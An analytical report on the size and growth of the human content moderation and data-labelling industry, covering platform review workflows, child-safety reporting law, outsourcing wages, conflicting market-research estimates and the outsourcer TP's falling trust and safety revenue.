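# The size and growth of the human content review industry, and the effect of child-safety law and generative AI on it

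## What content reviewers do and who pays for it

Content review is paid work in which people examine material, such as posts, images, videos or AI output, and decide whether it breaks a rule or which label it should carry. Most of it is either content moderation or data labelling. Content moderation, done partly by people and partly by software, means deciding whether to keep, restrict or remove material on an online service. Data labelling means marking, rating or writing the examples that AI models learn from or that developers test them with. Some reviewers work directly for a social network or an AI developer. Many others work for an outsourcer, a company that employs reviewers and sells their work to clients. Outsourcers usually sell moderation as "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from harm and abuse.

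Market researchers still forecast that the content review industry will grow about 8 to 15% a year, but the largest supplier and the largest platforms reported falling volumes or staff in 2026. These accounts conflict partly because they count different things.

### How a video reaches a reviewer

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes how the company reviews uploaded videos. Before a video appears, software checks its images, audio, title and description for violations. If the software finds none, the video goes live. If it detects a violation with high confidence, it removes the video without human involvement, which TikTok allows for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. Human moderators decide whether to remove doubtful videos.

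TikTok may review a video again after it is published. When users report a video, TikTok relies on software for obvious violations and on people for new or complicated ones. Its software also sends some videos with many views to moderators, even if no one has reported them. On YouTube, a trained person reviews a video flagged by a user before the company acts on it, unless the video is spam or a re-upload of one YouTube has already judged.

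The video now joins a queue. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each reviewer has a queue of posts, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Meta ranks the posts by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. Software also matches each post to someone with the right language and subject knowledge. The reviewer sees the post in a standard layout, with a search function for the rules and a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, according to Meta's *Training review teams*. Some decisions are quick, such as those on nude images that the software missed. Others depend on context. People may use a racial slur as an insult or with pride, and whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other. Reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists.

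Joshua Sklar, a former moderator in Austin, reviewed 500 to 700 posts a shift, or one every 40 to 60 seconds over eight hours, according to The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Sklar worked for the consulting firm Accenture, whose workers said they could lose their jobs if their error rate exceeded 5%.

When TikTok removes a video, it tells the uploader why. If the uploader appeals, a moderator decides whether to restore the video. Moderators may review the same video at upload, after a report, after a surge in views and on appeal, or not at all. How much human work a platform needs depends on how much people post and how confident the platform requires its software to be.

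*Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, cites an analysis of the public database where platforms log their moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires online services to deal with illegal content, protect minors and report on their moderation. The analysis found that, across major platforms, software made 97% of the detections of possible violations and carried out more than half of the removals with no person involved. The 97% covers only detection, and a post that software has detected may still need a human decision.

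### When the video shows child abuse

TikTok checks uploads for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing them with lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that analysts have already confirmed as CSAM. It can block files that match, and PwC counts hash matching among the tasks that companies can automate fully. New material is not on these lists. Other software may flag it or a user may report it, and a moderator may then have to look at it.

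According to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, current US law requires an online service that knows of apparent CSAM to report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit. The service must then preserve the material for a year. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report risks a fine of up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeat. The law does not require services to search for such material, so its effect on demand for reviewers is indirect.

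NCMEC's analysts then do their own review, labeling files by type of content and by the child's estimated age so that police can find the urgent cases. They labeled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Analysts review an image or video at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies. NCMEC sends the reports to police, often abroad, since 77% of those in 2025 involved uploads by users outside the United States. The analysts do much the same work as a platform's moderators, but the US Department of Justice provides part of the funding.

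### How an AI developer buys labels

A job that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ordered in late 2021 shows how labelling works. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructed it from internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. OpenAI wanted software that could detect toxic text, and needed examples that people had already sorted to train it. It signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcer with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI then sent tens of thousands of passages to Kenya.

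Sama assigned about three dozen people to the work, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read and labelled passages of 100 to more than 1,000 words. Workers said the target was 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama said it was 70. More senior labellers, called quality analysts, checked the results. The instructions did not cover every case. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a rape victim later seems to consent counted as sexual violence, and the documents contain no reply. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it eventually built into ChatGPT, and the work also helped the company remove toxic text from its training data.

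In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A sample batch included some images in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, ending the job eight months early. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images in that category.

### Where moderation and labelling meet

Sama also supplied moderators to Facebook, so it was selling both services, as outsourcers commonly do. TaskUs, a Texas-based outsourcer, lists content moderation under trust and safety and data labelling under AI services in its *2025 Annual Report*. But it uses "specialized moderators" for part of the AI work, including labelling harmful content and provoking models into bad answers to find their weak points.

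Workers also move between content moderation and data labelling. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 81 current and former data workers. Nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. Seventy-eight had been content moderators, and 18 of those had also labelled data. The African Content Moderators Union circulated the questionnaire through its network, and most respondents were out of work at the time, so the proportion may not hold for the industry as a whole. Still, the survey shows that separate head counts of moderators and labellers can count the same person twice.

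Reviewers who only moderate also produce labels. When Meta's reviewers remove a post, they mark which policy it broke, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that these marks help improve the software that searches for similar posts. Moderators therefore help train some of the software that takes over their easier cases.

Spending on either moderation or labelling can grow while spending on the other shrinks, because platforms buy moderation to enforce their rules and comply with the law, whereas AI developers buy labels to build products. Moderation continues for as long as a platform is open, in close to real time, and a wrong decision affects a user who can complain. A labelling job ends when the developer has the examples it ordered, and the developer may not order more. Much labelling also involves no disturbing material. TaskUs, for example, employs people to mark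 up images and sensor readings for self-driving vehicles, and to give feedback on answers in biology or mathematics.

### From volunteers to contractors

Online moderation began largely as unpaid work. Pidoux and colleagues recount that in the 1990s tens of thousands of volunteers managed chatrooms for the internet provider AOL. Facebook's need for paid reviewers grew quickly after a 2007 settlement with New York's attorney general, in which it agreed to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user's complaint. Its own staff could not keep up, and in 2012 it sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to train Accenture workers. Accenture supplied a few dozen reviewers at first, about 300 by 2015 and about 3,000 a year later. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicised the hiring of thousands more, and by 2021 the company said it had 15,000 reviewers, more than a third of them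 at Accenture. In 2019, after press reports about its Arizona office, Cognizant, another of Facebook's suppliers, announced that it would leave the business. It expected to lose at least $240 million in revenue and 6,000 jobs.

As a result, a platform or AI developer hires an outsourcer, the outsourcer sometimes hires a subcontractor or staffing agency, and one of these firms employs the worker. Facebook hired at least ten consulting and staffing firms after 2012, which in turn used subcontractors. Facebook supplied the rules and review software, while the outsourcers supplied the workers and handled their pay and complaints. Facebook has cited this division in court to argue that it was not liable for harm to moderators employed by other firms.

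Outsourced workers may not know who the client is. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite an investigation which found that Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms. Some contracts in Africa also use the title "customer service representative" for people who moderate, label data and answer customers in the same job, which makes reviewers hard to find in employment statistics.

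### Prices, wages and the choice of country

Outsourcers have mostly sold moderation through what PwC calls time-and-materials contracts, in which the client pays for hours worked plus expenses. Accenture took in $50 or more an hour for each US moderator, while starting pay in some cities was $18, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook is Subcontracting Its Content Moderation for Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (2021). Based on these figures, Foxglove, a legal group that represents moderators, wrote that Accenture makes nearly three dollars for every dollar it pays a moderator, though this is revenue rather than profit. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo calculated that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Sama's spokesperson said that its hourly rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits,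 quality analysts and team leaders.

A client may instead pay by the seat, a fixed monthly price for each position the outsourcer keeps filled, or by the item. In Sama's image pilot, OpenAI paid $787.50 for 1,400 images, or about 56 cents each, though this was for collecting the images rather than judging them. The pricing unit determines who gains from automation. Under hourly or seat pricing, the outsourcer's income depends on the number of people working, so software that halves the reviewing time also halves the bill unless the rate rises. Under item pricing, the outsourcer keeps the saving, at least until the client renegotiates.

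Wages explain much of where the work is done. Cognizant's Facebook moderators in Arizona earned $28,800 a year, or $2,400 a month, according to Casey Newton's reporting for The Verge. In the African survey, 34 of the 58 people who answered the question on pay earned between $251 and $500 a month. At the end of 2025, about 38,100 of TaskUs's 65,500 staff, across all its services, were in the Philippines. Historical ties, such as those between France and Madagascar, also play a part, as does the freedom to expand or cut a workforce quickly.

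Some reports need a reviewer who knows the language. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives the example of a Tagalog post reported in the middle of the night in the Philippines, which needs a Tagalog speaker who is awake somewhere. Facebook sends reports of nudity, which need no translation, to reviewers anywhere. Work that does not depend on language can move wherever labour is cheap. Work can also move between firms in the same country. Two of the survey's co-authors lost their jobs at Sama when their Facebook project passed to another outsourcer, Majorel. A closed site or a round of dismissals may therefore mean that the work has gone elsewhere, and only figures for the whole chain can show whether there is less of it.

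### Three ways to count the industry

The size of the industry can refer to spending on outsourced reviewers, spending on moderation software, or the platforms' own staff. Companies such as Accenture and TaskUs receive the spending on outsourced reviewers. Even this category is loosely defined, since TaskUs includes identity checks and fraud investigation in its trust and safety revenue.

Software often makes up most of the published market figures. Morgan Lewis' *Emerging Market Trend* (2023), a law firm's overview of moderation outsourcing, estimates the market at $13 billion in 2022, with 58% spent on "solutions", meaning stand-alone products. That leaves roughly $5.5 billion for services. When a platform replaces contractors with purchased software, its spending moves from services to solutions, so the total can rise while the number of reviewers falls.

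Market estimates can miss the platforms' own staff, because no supplier bills for them, but head counts can include suppliers' workers. The 15,000 reviewers that Facebook reported in 2021 included thousands at Accenture, whose cost was already part of outsourced spending, so the figure of over 15,000 in Meta's *Detecting violations* may not be a count of employees alone. TikTok's "thousands" of safety professionals include people who write policies and build detection tools as well as people who watch videos. Adding a platform's head count to its suppliers' would count some reviewers twice, and neither number covers the people who label data for AI developers.

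## Published estimates of the market

Most published figures for the size of the content moderation market come from syndicated reports, which research firms write once and sell to multiple buyers. The firms usually call the market "content moderation solutions" and count both software and services in it. Their figures for 2025 range from about $7.8 billion to $13.3 billion, with forecast growth of roughly 8 to 15% a year. Other analysts survey outsourcing companies and estimate only the outsourced work.

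### The range of the estimates

LP Information gives the lowest estimate for 2025, and The Business Research Company's *Content Moderation Solutions Global Market Report 2026* gives the highest. 360iResearch's *Content Moderation Solutions Market* estimates $9.9 billion, and Global Info Research's *Global Content Moderation Solutions Market 2026 by Company, Regions, Type and Application* estimates $11.8 billion. *Content Moderation Services*, from Market Glass (formerly Global Industry Analysts), starts from 2024.

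Several others forecast faster growth, including *Content Moderation Service Market Outlook* (2025), *Content Moderation Solutions Market Growth Analysis* and Market.us Scoop's *Content Moderation Services Market Grow Significantly at 12.50%*. *Global Data Content Moderation Solutions Market Size Study & Forecast* puts the market at $10.97 billion in 2024 and forecasts growth of 13.4% a year until 2035.

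Three estimates are narrower. Everest Group's *User Safety Redefined in the Generative AI Era* (2024) covers only outsourced trust and safety work. LP Information sells separate estimates for automated moderation (*Global Content Moderation Automation Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2026-2032*) and AI moderation (*Global AI Content Moderation Solutions Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2026-2032*).

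| Publisher or report | Starting value | Forecast | Growth a year | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP Information | $7.84bn (2025) | $14.83bn (2032) | 9.5% | Software and services |
| 360iResearch | $9.87bn (2025) | $18.22bn (2032) | 9.1% | Software and services |
| Global Info Research | $11.82bn (2025) | $20.28bn (2032) | 8.1% | Software and services |
| The Business Research Company | $13.31bn (2025) | $26.14bn (2030) | 14.5% | Software and services |
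| Market Glass | $11.1bn (2024) | $19.5bn (2030) | 9.9% | Software and services |
| *Content Moderation Service Market Outlook* | $11.22bn (2025) | $27.4bn (2032) | 13.6% | Software and services |
| *Content Moderation Solutions Market Growth Analysis* | $8.53bn (2024) | $29.21bn (2034) | 13.1% | "Solutions" |
| Market.us Scoop | $10.1bn (2023) | $32.8bn (2033) | 12.5% | "Services" |
| Everest Group | $9.2–9.7bn (2023) | $12.4–12.8bn (2026) | 7–12% | Outsourced trust and safety only |
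| LP Information | $0.70bn (2025) | $1.22bn (2032) | 8.3% | Automated moderation only |
| LP Information | $0.65bn (2025) | $1.18bn (2032) | 9.1% | AI moderation only |

The growth figures are compound annual growth rates (CAGR). A CAGR is the constant yearly rate that would take a market from its starting value to its final value. For a market that goes from V₀ to V₁ in n years, the rate is (V₁/V₀)^(1/n) − 1. LP Information's figures give (14,830/7,835.3)^(1/7) − 1, or about 9.5%. A CAGR doesn't show how the market changed between the two end points, and a publisher can choose the rate first and calculate the final value from it.

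The gap between the estimates also widens over time. The highest figure for 2025 is 1.7 times the lowest. At the stated 9.5% growth rate, LP Information's estimate would reach about $12.3 billion in 2030, less than half the $26.1 billion that The Business Research Company forecasts for that year.

Differences in scope do not explain why The Business Research Company's total is a third higher than 360iResearch's, because its scope appears to be narrower. The Business Research Company counts only goods and services that one party sells to another, so it should leave out a platform's own staff. 360iResearch lists in-house moderation among its segments, which suggests it counts some work platforms do for themselves.

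The estimates also cannot be used as a time series. The $13 billion that Morgan Lewis quoted for 2022 is larger than four of the five whole-market figures for 2025 in the table. Comparing it with those four would suggest that the market had shrunk, although every publisher reports growth.

### How the reports are made and sold

Market estimates are usually top-down or bottom-up. A top-down estimate starts from a larger total, such as all spending on online safety, and takes a share of it. A bottom-up estimate adds up suppliers' sales, so it needs each supplier's revenue from moderation. TaskUs, for example, does not report that revenue separately.

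360iResearch discloses more about its method than most firms. It lists both approaches and says it interviewed platform operators, safety leaders, lawyers and moderation managers about how companies organise moderation, choose suppliers and judge results. It then compared the answers with policy documents, suppliers' product literature and academic work. This is a reasonable way to learn how moderation works, but none of the interview topics is spending, and the firm does not explain how the interviews informed the $9.87 billion figure.

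Many of the publishers rely on templates. LP Information lists "range anxiety", which normally means drivers' fear that an electric car will run out of charge, among the challenges facing the moderation market. The text of LP Information's *Global AI Content Moderation Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2025-2031* describes the market for an operating table used in X-ray imaging of blood vessels and lists medical equipment makers as the leading companies. The table of contents covers moderation. The market size and growth rate are blank.

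APO Research likewise offers a moderation report with a blank for the market size and "xx%" for its growth, and *Global Trust and Safety Services Market 2025* has the same gaps. Publishers seem to put some reports on sale before anyone has made the estimates. LP Information tells buyers that some of its reports still need new data and that it will send them within 48 hours of an order.

LP Information, Global Info Research and APO Research use the same paragraph to explain why businesses need moderation. LP Information and Global Info Research also both give the five largest suppliers about 22% of the market and the Asia-Pacific region about 43%, though their market totals differ by $4 billion. Independent studies with such different totals would be unlikely to reach the same shares, so there are probably fewer separate estimates than publishers.

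LP Information charges $3,660 for a single-user licence to its January 2024 edition. The Business Research Company charges $4,490 for a single user and $8,490 for a whole enterprise. It markets its report to strategists, marketers and senior managers, and suggests using it to support presentations. Most other people see only the headline figures, which the publishers give away as advertising. Market.us Scoop invites other websites to republish its data if they link back to it. The source of a figure is easily lost once others repeat it. Morgan Lewis, for example, named no source for the $13 billion figure or for its statement that 69% of companies used cloud-based moderation.

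### The same figures for different years

LP Information's *Global Content Moderation Solutions Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2024-2030* (2024) valued the market at $7,835.3 million in 2023 and forecast that it would grow 9.5% a year to $14,830 million in 2030. The later edition gives the same amounts and growth rate for 2025 and 2032, which suggests that the publisher did not measure the market again.

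The 2024 edition's forecast implies a market of about $9.4 billion by 2025, but the later edition implies no growth in the two years to 2025. LP Information neither lowered its forecast nor explained the difference. The two editions' market estimates match to the nearest $100,000, which cannot be a coincidence, and the market shares and list of 19 profiled companies are also unchanged. The firm most likely changed the dates and kept the numbers, so its 9.5% growth rate is not evidence of growth in either period.

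360iResearch's editions show a milder version of the problem. The previous edition put the market at $9.03 billion in 2024, estimated $9.87 billion for 2025 and forecast $18.22 billion for 2032. The new edition gives the 2025 estimate as the market's value in that year and repeats the forecast for 2032. The dates are consistent, but the firm changed neither figure after a year of new information, although it writes that US tariffs in 2025 changed how companies buy moderation, staff it and choose where to run their software.

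### How much of the market is services

The services part of the total is the most relevant to human reviewers. Market Glass's summary does not give a 2024 figure for services, but one can be calculated from its other figures. The firm expects a market of $19.5 billion in 2030, of which $11.7 billion is "solutions", leaving $7.8 billion for services. It expects services to grow by 12.5% a year from 2024 to 2030, so the implied 2024 value is 7.8/1.125⁶, or about $3.9 billion.

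The firm expects solutions to grow by 8.4% a year, so the same calculation gives 11.7/1.084⁶, or about $7.2 billion, for 2024. The two parts add up to $11.1 billion, which matches the stated total for that year. Services would rise from about 35% of the market in 2024 to 40% in 2030.

Global Info Research and Market Glass publish fairly similar totals for the market but disagree on how much of it is services. Global Info Research puts services at about 77%, which would be $9.1 billion in 2025, while Market Glass's figures imply about $4.3 billion, with products making up most of the market. This difference matters more to reviewers than the size of the total, because their work is sold as a service.

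Even if publishers agreed on a figure for services, it would not measure human review. The Business Research Company divides services into implementation, training and support, consulting, and monitoring and reporting, so the category includes work such as installing a filter, in which no one reviews a post. The firm lists spending on the "human moderation workforce" under a different heading. 360iResearch separates "managed moderation services", in which a supplier runs the reviewing for a client, from "professional services" such as advice. But the price of managed moderation also covers managers, offices, software and profit. Figures for services also exclude the platforms' own reviewers.

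The $3.9 billion estimate gives little indication of how many people do this work, because hourly rates vary widely between countries. If all of it paid for reviewing and each reviewer worked 2,000 hours a year, it would pay for about 39,000 people at the $50 an hour that Accenture reportedly charged for a US moderator, or about 155,000 at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama for work in Kenya. The market reports do not include the number of hours of review that clients bought in each country.

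### Estimates of automation alone

LP Information estimates the 2025 market for automated moderation at $703 million for all automation and $645 million for AI, far below the other software estimates. Global Info Research's shares imply software sales of about $2.7 billion in that year, and Market Glass's figures imply solutions worth about $7.8 billion. Platforms build much of their detection software themselves, which an estimate that counts only sales would leave out. Most moderation decisions could therefore be automated even if the automation market is small.

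The narrower estimates also seem hard to reconcile with LP Information's estimate of the whole market. The firm expects automation to grow by 8.3% a year and the whole market by 9.5%, so automation would fall from about 9% of the $7.8 billion market in 2025 to about 8% of the $14.8 billion market in 2032. The rest of the market would have to grow by about 9.7% a year. Yet LP Information also writes that AI makes review tens of times more efficient than a purely manual process. If that were true, clients would have good reason to move money from people to software, and automation should gain share. The firm probably made the estimates separately and did not reconcile them.

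### Analysts who survey the suppliers

Rickard, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) assessed 28 suppliers for Everest Group, a research firm that advises companies on outsourcing, in *Trust and Safety Services PEAK Matrix® Assessment 2025*. They used an annual questionnaire, interviews with suppliers and checks with the suppliers' clients, so their data can include contracts that no company publishes.

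Everest Group's *Augmented Intelligence* (2023) estimated that companies spent $4.8–5.3 billion on outsourced trust and safety in 2020, $7.0–7.5 billion in 2021 and $8.5–9.0 billion in 2022. It forecast $9.4–10.4 billion for 2023 and $11.8–13.4 billion for 2025. A year later the firm lowered its 2023 figure to $9.2–9.7 billion and forecast $12.4–12.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 and 2026 forecasts have the same midpoint, $12.6 billion, so the firm now expected the market to reach that size a year later than it had before.

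Everest Group's figures are more credible than LP Information's because the firm revised its forecast when growth slowed more than expected, from 22–27% in 2022 to 5–10% in 2023. Its figures from 2024 onwards are still forecasts, however, and the firm assumed that growth would recover to 7–12% a year.

Everest Group's figures are hard to reconcile with the syndicated ones. Its 2023 estimate for outsourced work alone is higher than LP Information's estimate for the whole market, including software, in either 2023 or 2025. It expected outsourced work to total $10.2–10.6 billion in 2024, more than two and a half times the value of services implied by Market Glass's figures. Part of the difference arises because Everest Group counts data annotation (labelling) as trust and safety work.

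Estimates of market share also differ. Everest Group's 2024 edition gives the nine largest providers 80–85% of the market. The five largest must therefore hold at least 44%, twice the 22% reported for the top five by LP Information and Global Info Research, whose market also includes software. Everest Group's own figures also vary. In 2023 it wrote that the top eight held "more than 45%". Mergers, which that edition discusses, could explain some of the increase.

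The suppliers who provide the data also have a stake in the result. Everest Group warns that companies in its reports may be its customers and that it has not audited what they tell it. Concentrix, an outsourcer, advertises that Everest Group named it a "Leader" in trust and safety for the fifth year in a row. In a notice in its ranking of another market, *Financial Crime and Compliance (FCC) Operations Services PEAK Matrix®* (Doshi, Upardrasta and colleagues, 2025), Everest Group says that it licenses extracts to third parties for marketing, and that no one pays to appear or to influence a ranking. Even without payment, a supplier that hopes for a good rating has a reason to present its business as growing.

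Avasant, a consulting firm, evaluated 70 suppliers for *Transforming Trust and Safety Through AI-driven, Scalable, and Resilient Content Operations* (2025) and reported that their revenue grew by about 11.2%. Its method, described in *Content Trust and Safety Business Process Transformation 2025–2026 Market Insights™* (2025), combines talks with executives and suppliers, analysts' research and its own consulting experience. The 11.2% is close to the middle of the syndicated forecasts, but it measures suppliers' revenue rather than their number of employees.

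In Avasant's breakdown by client, the share of suppliers' revenue from e-commerce and online marketplaces rose from 3% to 10%, which the firm attributes to the need for fraud prevention and trust in transactions. Avasant does not give the period for this rise. If it was the same year as the 11.2% growth, then for every $100 of initial revenue, revenue from e-commerce rose from $3 to about $11, and revenue from all other clients rose from $97 to about $100. E-commerce would then account for nearly three-quarters of the growth, and spending by all other clients, including social media companies, would have risen by about 3%. If the shift took several years, the contrast between the two groups would be weaker. Avasant also found that medium-sized clients had overtaken very large ones as the biggest source of revenue. Suppliers' revenue could therefore have grown strongly even if orders from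 the largest platforms were flat or falling.

### What the publishers say drives growth

The publishers most often attribute growth to the volume of material that users post. Acute Market Reports' *Content Moderation Solutions Market*, which forecasts growth of 13.3% a year, treats this volume as the main cause. Lucintel's *Content Moderation Market Report* (2025), which forecasts 12.1%, cites both this volume and concern about online safety. The Business Research Company supports its forecast of 14.5% a year by citing a 3.2% rise in the number of social media users in the year to April 2023. User growth is far below the forecast market growth, so spending per user would have to rise steeply, and the firm does not explain why it would.

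Some firms also attribute demand to regulation. Market Glass cites the EU's Digital Services Act and India's IT Rules, and writes that laws on online safety, hate speech, child protection and misinformation push platforms to buy professional moderation. It gives no monetary figure for child protection. Avasant emphasises new rules in the EU, the UK and India, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, and expects enforcement to sustain investment. LP Information attributes European demand for AI moderation to compliance, and argues that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has made manual review essential. However, the GDPR governs personal data rather than harmful posts.

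These publishers forecast a single total and name regulation among the reasons for it, but none measures how much spending any law has caused. Their forecasts therefore cannot be used to tell whether regulation accounts for most of the growth or hardly any. An analyst could measure a law's effect by comparing spending by platforms just above and just below the size at which a legal duty begins, or spending in one country before and after its law took effect.

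The claims about generative AI are more specific but no better measured. Everest Group predicted in 2024 that generative AI would raise spending on outsourced trust and safety, because automation would not fully offset the surge in content. Growth in that spending slowed sharply in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, which gives the prediction little support. Everest Group had blamed weaker growth on the economic downturn in the United States and Europe. That may be right, but a single yearly total cannot separate the effect of the downturn from the effect of AI.

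Everest Group's later work suggests that generative AI has changed what clients buy. In the survey of 28 suppliers, Rickard and colleagues found that demand for specialised moderation, data labelling and AI safety services had increased, while demand for traditional moderation had "matured". Everest Group's *Trust and Safety State of the Market 2025* describes trust and safety as expanding from moderation into the safety and compliance of AI systems. The firm's *Unpacking 2025, Anticipating 2026* reports continued investment in checking AI output for errors and bias, and in red teaming (deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses). Suppliers can sell this work as trust and safety, so the market can grow even if clients don't order more review of users' posts.

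PwC goes further in its July 2026 outlook, expecting the volume of front-line moderation, the routine reviewing that outsourcers have sold in bulk, to level off and eventually decline even as platforms grow. It expects more work on appeals, ambiguous cases and the testing of AI systems, which needs scarcer skills. It also warns that running AI at scale does not always cost less than employing reviewers. PwC gives neither a date for the decline nor an estimate of spending, and like Avasant it sells advice on the changes it predicts. The market could still grow in dollars under this outlook, since clients may pay more for each specialist and more for software.

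## What outsourcers' accounts show

Suppliers' accounts are a check on market researchers' forecasts, because a market can't grow by 8 to 15% a year for long unless its suppliers' revenue grows too. Listed companies must publish audited accounts every year. Many also publish quarterly revenue, which is usually unaudited, although regulators can punish companies that mislead investors. TP, the French outsourcer formerly called Teleperformance, is the largest supplier of moderation, and its revenue from trust and safety appears to have fallen by about 30% in a year.

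### TP's growth in 2025

TP works in close to 100 countries and earns most of its money from customer service for other companies. Its Core Services division includes customer service, back-office work, trust and safety, and data services for AI developers. The smaller Specialized Services division includes interpreting and the processing of visa applications. TP also owns Majorel, the outsourcer that took over a Facebook project from Sama.

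According to TP's *2025 Annual Results* (2026), the group's revenue was €10,209 million in 2025, 0.7% less than in 2024. Like-for-like revenue, which excludes the effects of exchange rates and acquisitions, grew by 1.0%, or by 1.3% without the effect of hyperinflation. In the first quarter of 2026, TP's reported revenue fell by 6.9%, mostly because the euro had risen, while like-for-like revenue fell by 2.2%.

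TP's Core Services division grew by 2.7% like-for-like in 2025, helped in some places by trust and safety work. TP was starting new trust and safety contracts in Latin America, and volumes rose among media, gaming and retail clients in south-east Asia. In August 2025 Olivier Rigaudy, then the finance chief, told analysts that Core Services was accelerating, and called this "a key question" given the fears about AI, according to the *Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). TP (2025) reported in November that the division had grown by 3.9% in the third quarter.

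Growth in Core Services then slowed to 1.0% in the fourth quarter. TP attributed the slowdown to less work in clients' home countries and more offshore, in lower-cost countries.

### Three quarters of decline

TP's group revenue was €2,433 million in the first quarter of 2026. In *First-quarter 2026 revenue* (2026), TP attributed the decline in the Americas mainly to trust and safety, where automation had "led to lower volumes over the last quarters". Volumes must therefore have begun to fall in 2025, while TP was still telling investors about new trust and safety contracts. Both accounts can be true if the new contracts in Latin America and south-east Asia were smaller than the losses elsewhere.

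TP's revenue fell by 1.2% like-for-like in the second quarter of 2026. Its *2026 first half results* (2026) describe a sharp decrease in trust and safety in both of its regions, which the company attributed in the Americas to automation and stronger competition. TP also began to publish growth without trust and safety, which it had not done in its first-quarter statement. By that measure the group grew by 1.7% in the first half, whereas total revenue fell by 1.7%.

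TP's third-quarter revenue was €2,532 million, according to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026). It fell by 1.2% like-for-like but rose by 2.0% excluding trust and safety. Chief executive Jorge Amar said most of the group's business lines had done well but trust and safety remained under pressure.

In February, TP forecast that its like-for-like revenue would grow by 0 to 2% in 2026. It confirmed the forecast in April and again in July, when half-year revenue was already down. In November it forecast a fall of 1.5 to 2.5% instead, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026), and its shares fell the next day. TP said that the decline in trust and safety had accelerated and that conditions in its sector were worse than it had expected. It had underestimated the fall even though it could see its clients' orders.

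The new forecast also implies a worse fourth quarter. Revenue fell 1.5% in the first nine months, so a full-year fall of 1.5% would require a similar fall in the fourth quarter, slightly larger than the third quarter's. A full-year fall of 2%, the middle of the range, would require a fourth-quarter fall of about 3.5%. Both fourth-quarter falls are measured against the last quarter of 2025, which was weak.

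### The implied fall in trust and safety revenue

TP does not include trust and safety revenue in these statements, but its growth rates make an estimate possible. Let g be the group's growth, h the growth of everything except trust and safety, and s the share of trust and safety in the previous year's revenue. The group's growth is a weighted average of the two parts:

g = s × x + (1 − s) × h

where x is the change in trust and safety revenue. Solving for x gives:

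x = (g − (1 − s) × h) ÷ s

The remaining unknown is s, the share of trust and safety. Shortly after the company took the name TP, its chief executive designate told Verdict, a business technology website, that trust and safety was 10% of the business, or "roughly a billion euros". At that share, the change in trust and safety in the third quarter of 2026 is (−1.2% − 0.9 × 2.0%) ÷ 0.1, a fall of 30%.

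Trust and safety's assumed share of TP's revenue affects the estimated fall in that work much less in euros than in percentage terms. TP's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about €2,570 million at 2026 exchange rates. If trust and safety made up 10% of that, or €257 million, a 30% fall removed €77 million. The rest of the group, growing by 2%, added about €46 million. The resulting €31 million fall in group revenue matches the 1.2% decline that TP reported. If the share was only 7%, trust and safety revenue would have fallen by about 44%, but the fall in euros would still be about €79 million.

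Core Services had about 86% of the group's revenue in 2025. By the same method, trust and safety would be about 11.6% of the division's revenue.

| Quarter of 2026 | Core Services, like-for-like | Core Services without trust and safety | Implied change in trust and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.7% | about +1.7% | about −28% |
| Second | −1.0% | +2.9% | about −31% |
| Third | −1.0% | +2.9% | about −31% |

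The first-quarter figure without trust and safety is calculated from TP's second-quarter and half-year figures. For the half-year, the group figures imply a fall of 32% and the Core Services figures a fall of 29%, and rounding alone can't explain the difference. The estimates are therefore accurate only to within a few percentage points.

TP described an accelerating decline, which is hard to reconcile with falls of similar size in all three quarters. If trust and safety had been steady through 2025 and then fallen further each quarter, the yearly comparison would have worsened each time. The business may already have been shrinking during 2025, as TP's remark about "the last quarters" suggests. Its share would then have been below 10% by the third quarter of that year, and the true fall would be steeper. A share of 8%, for example, gives a fall of 38%.

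The estimated fall also depends on how TP defined trust and safety in the interview. The chief executive designate included data labelling for technology clients, while TP's 2026 statements treat data services for AI as a separate line with strong double-digit growth. If the 10% included labelling that TP now counts elsewhere, the share of trust and safety alone is smaller and its fall is larger. If some labelling is still in the line and is growing, moderation must have fallen by more than the line as a whole. But the new contracts in Latin America and south-east Asia could have raised the share above 10%, and a share of 12% would reduce the estimated fall to about 25%.

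TP is large enough for its decline to affect the whole market. Its billion euros would be about a tenth of the outsourced spending that Everest Group expected for 2024. If TP still had that share when its revenue fell by 30%, the loss would take about three percentage points off market growth. Other suppliers would then have to grow by roughly 11–17% for the market to grow by the 7–12% a year that Everest Group forecast.

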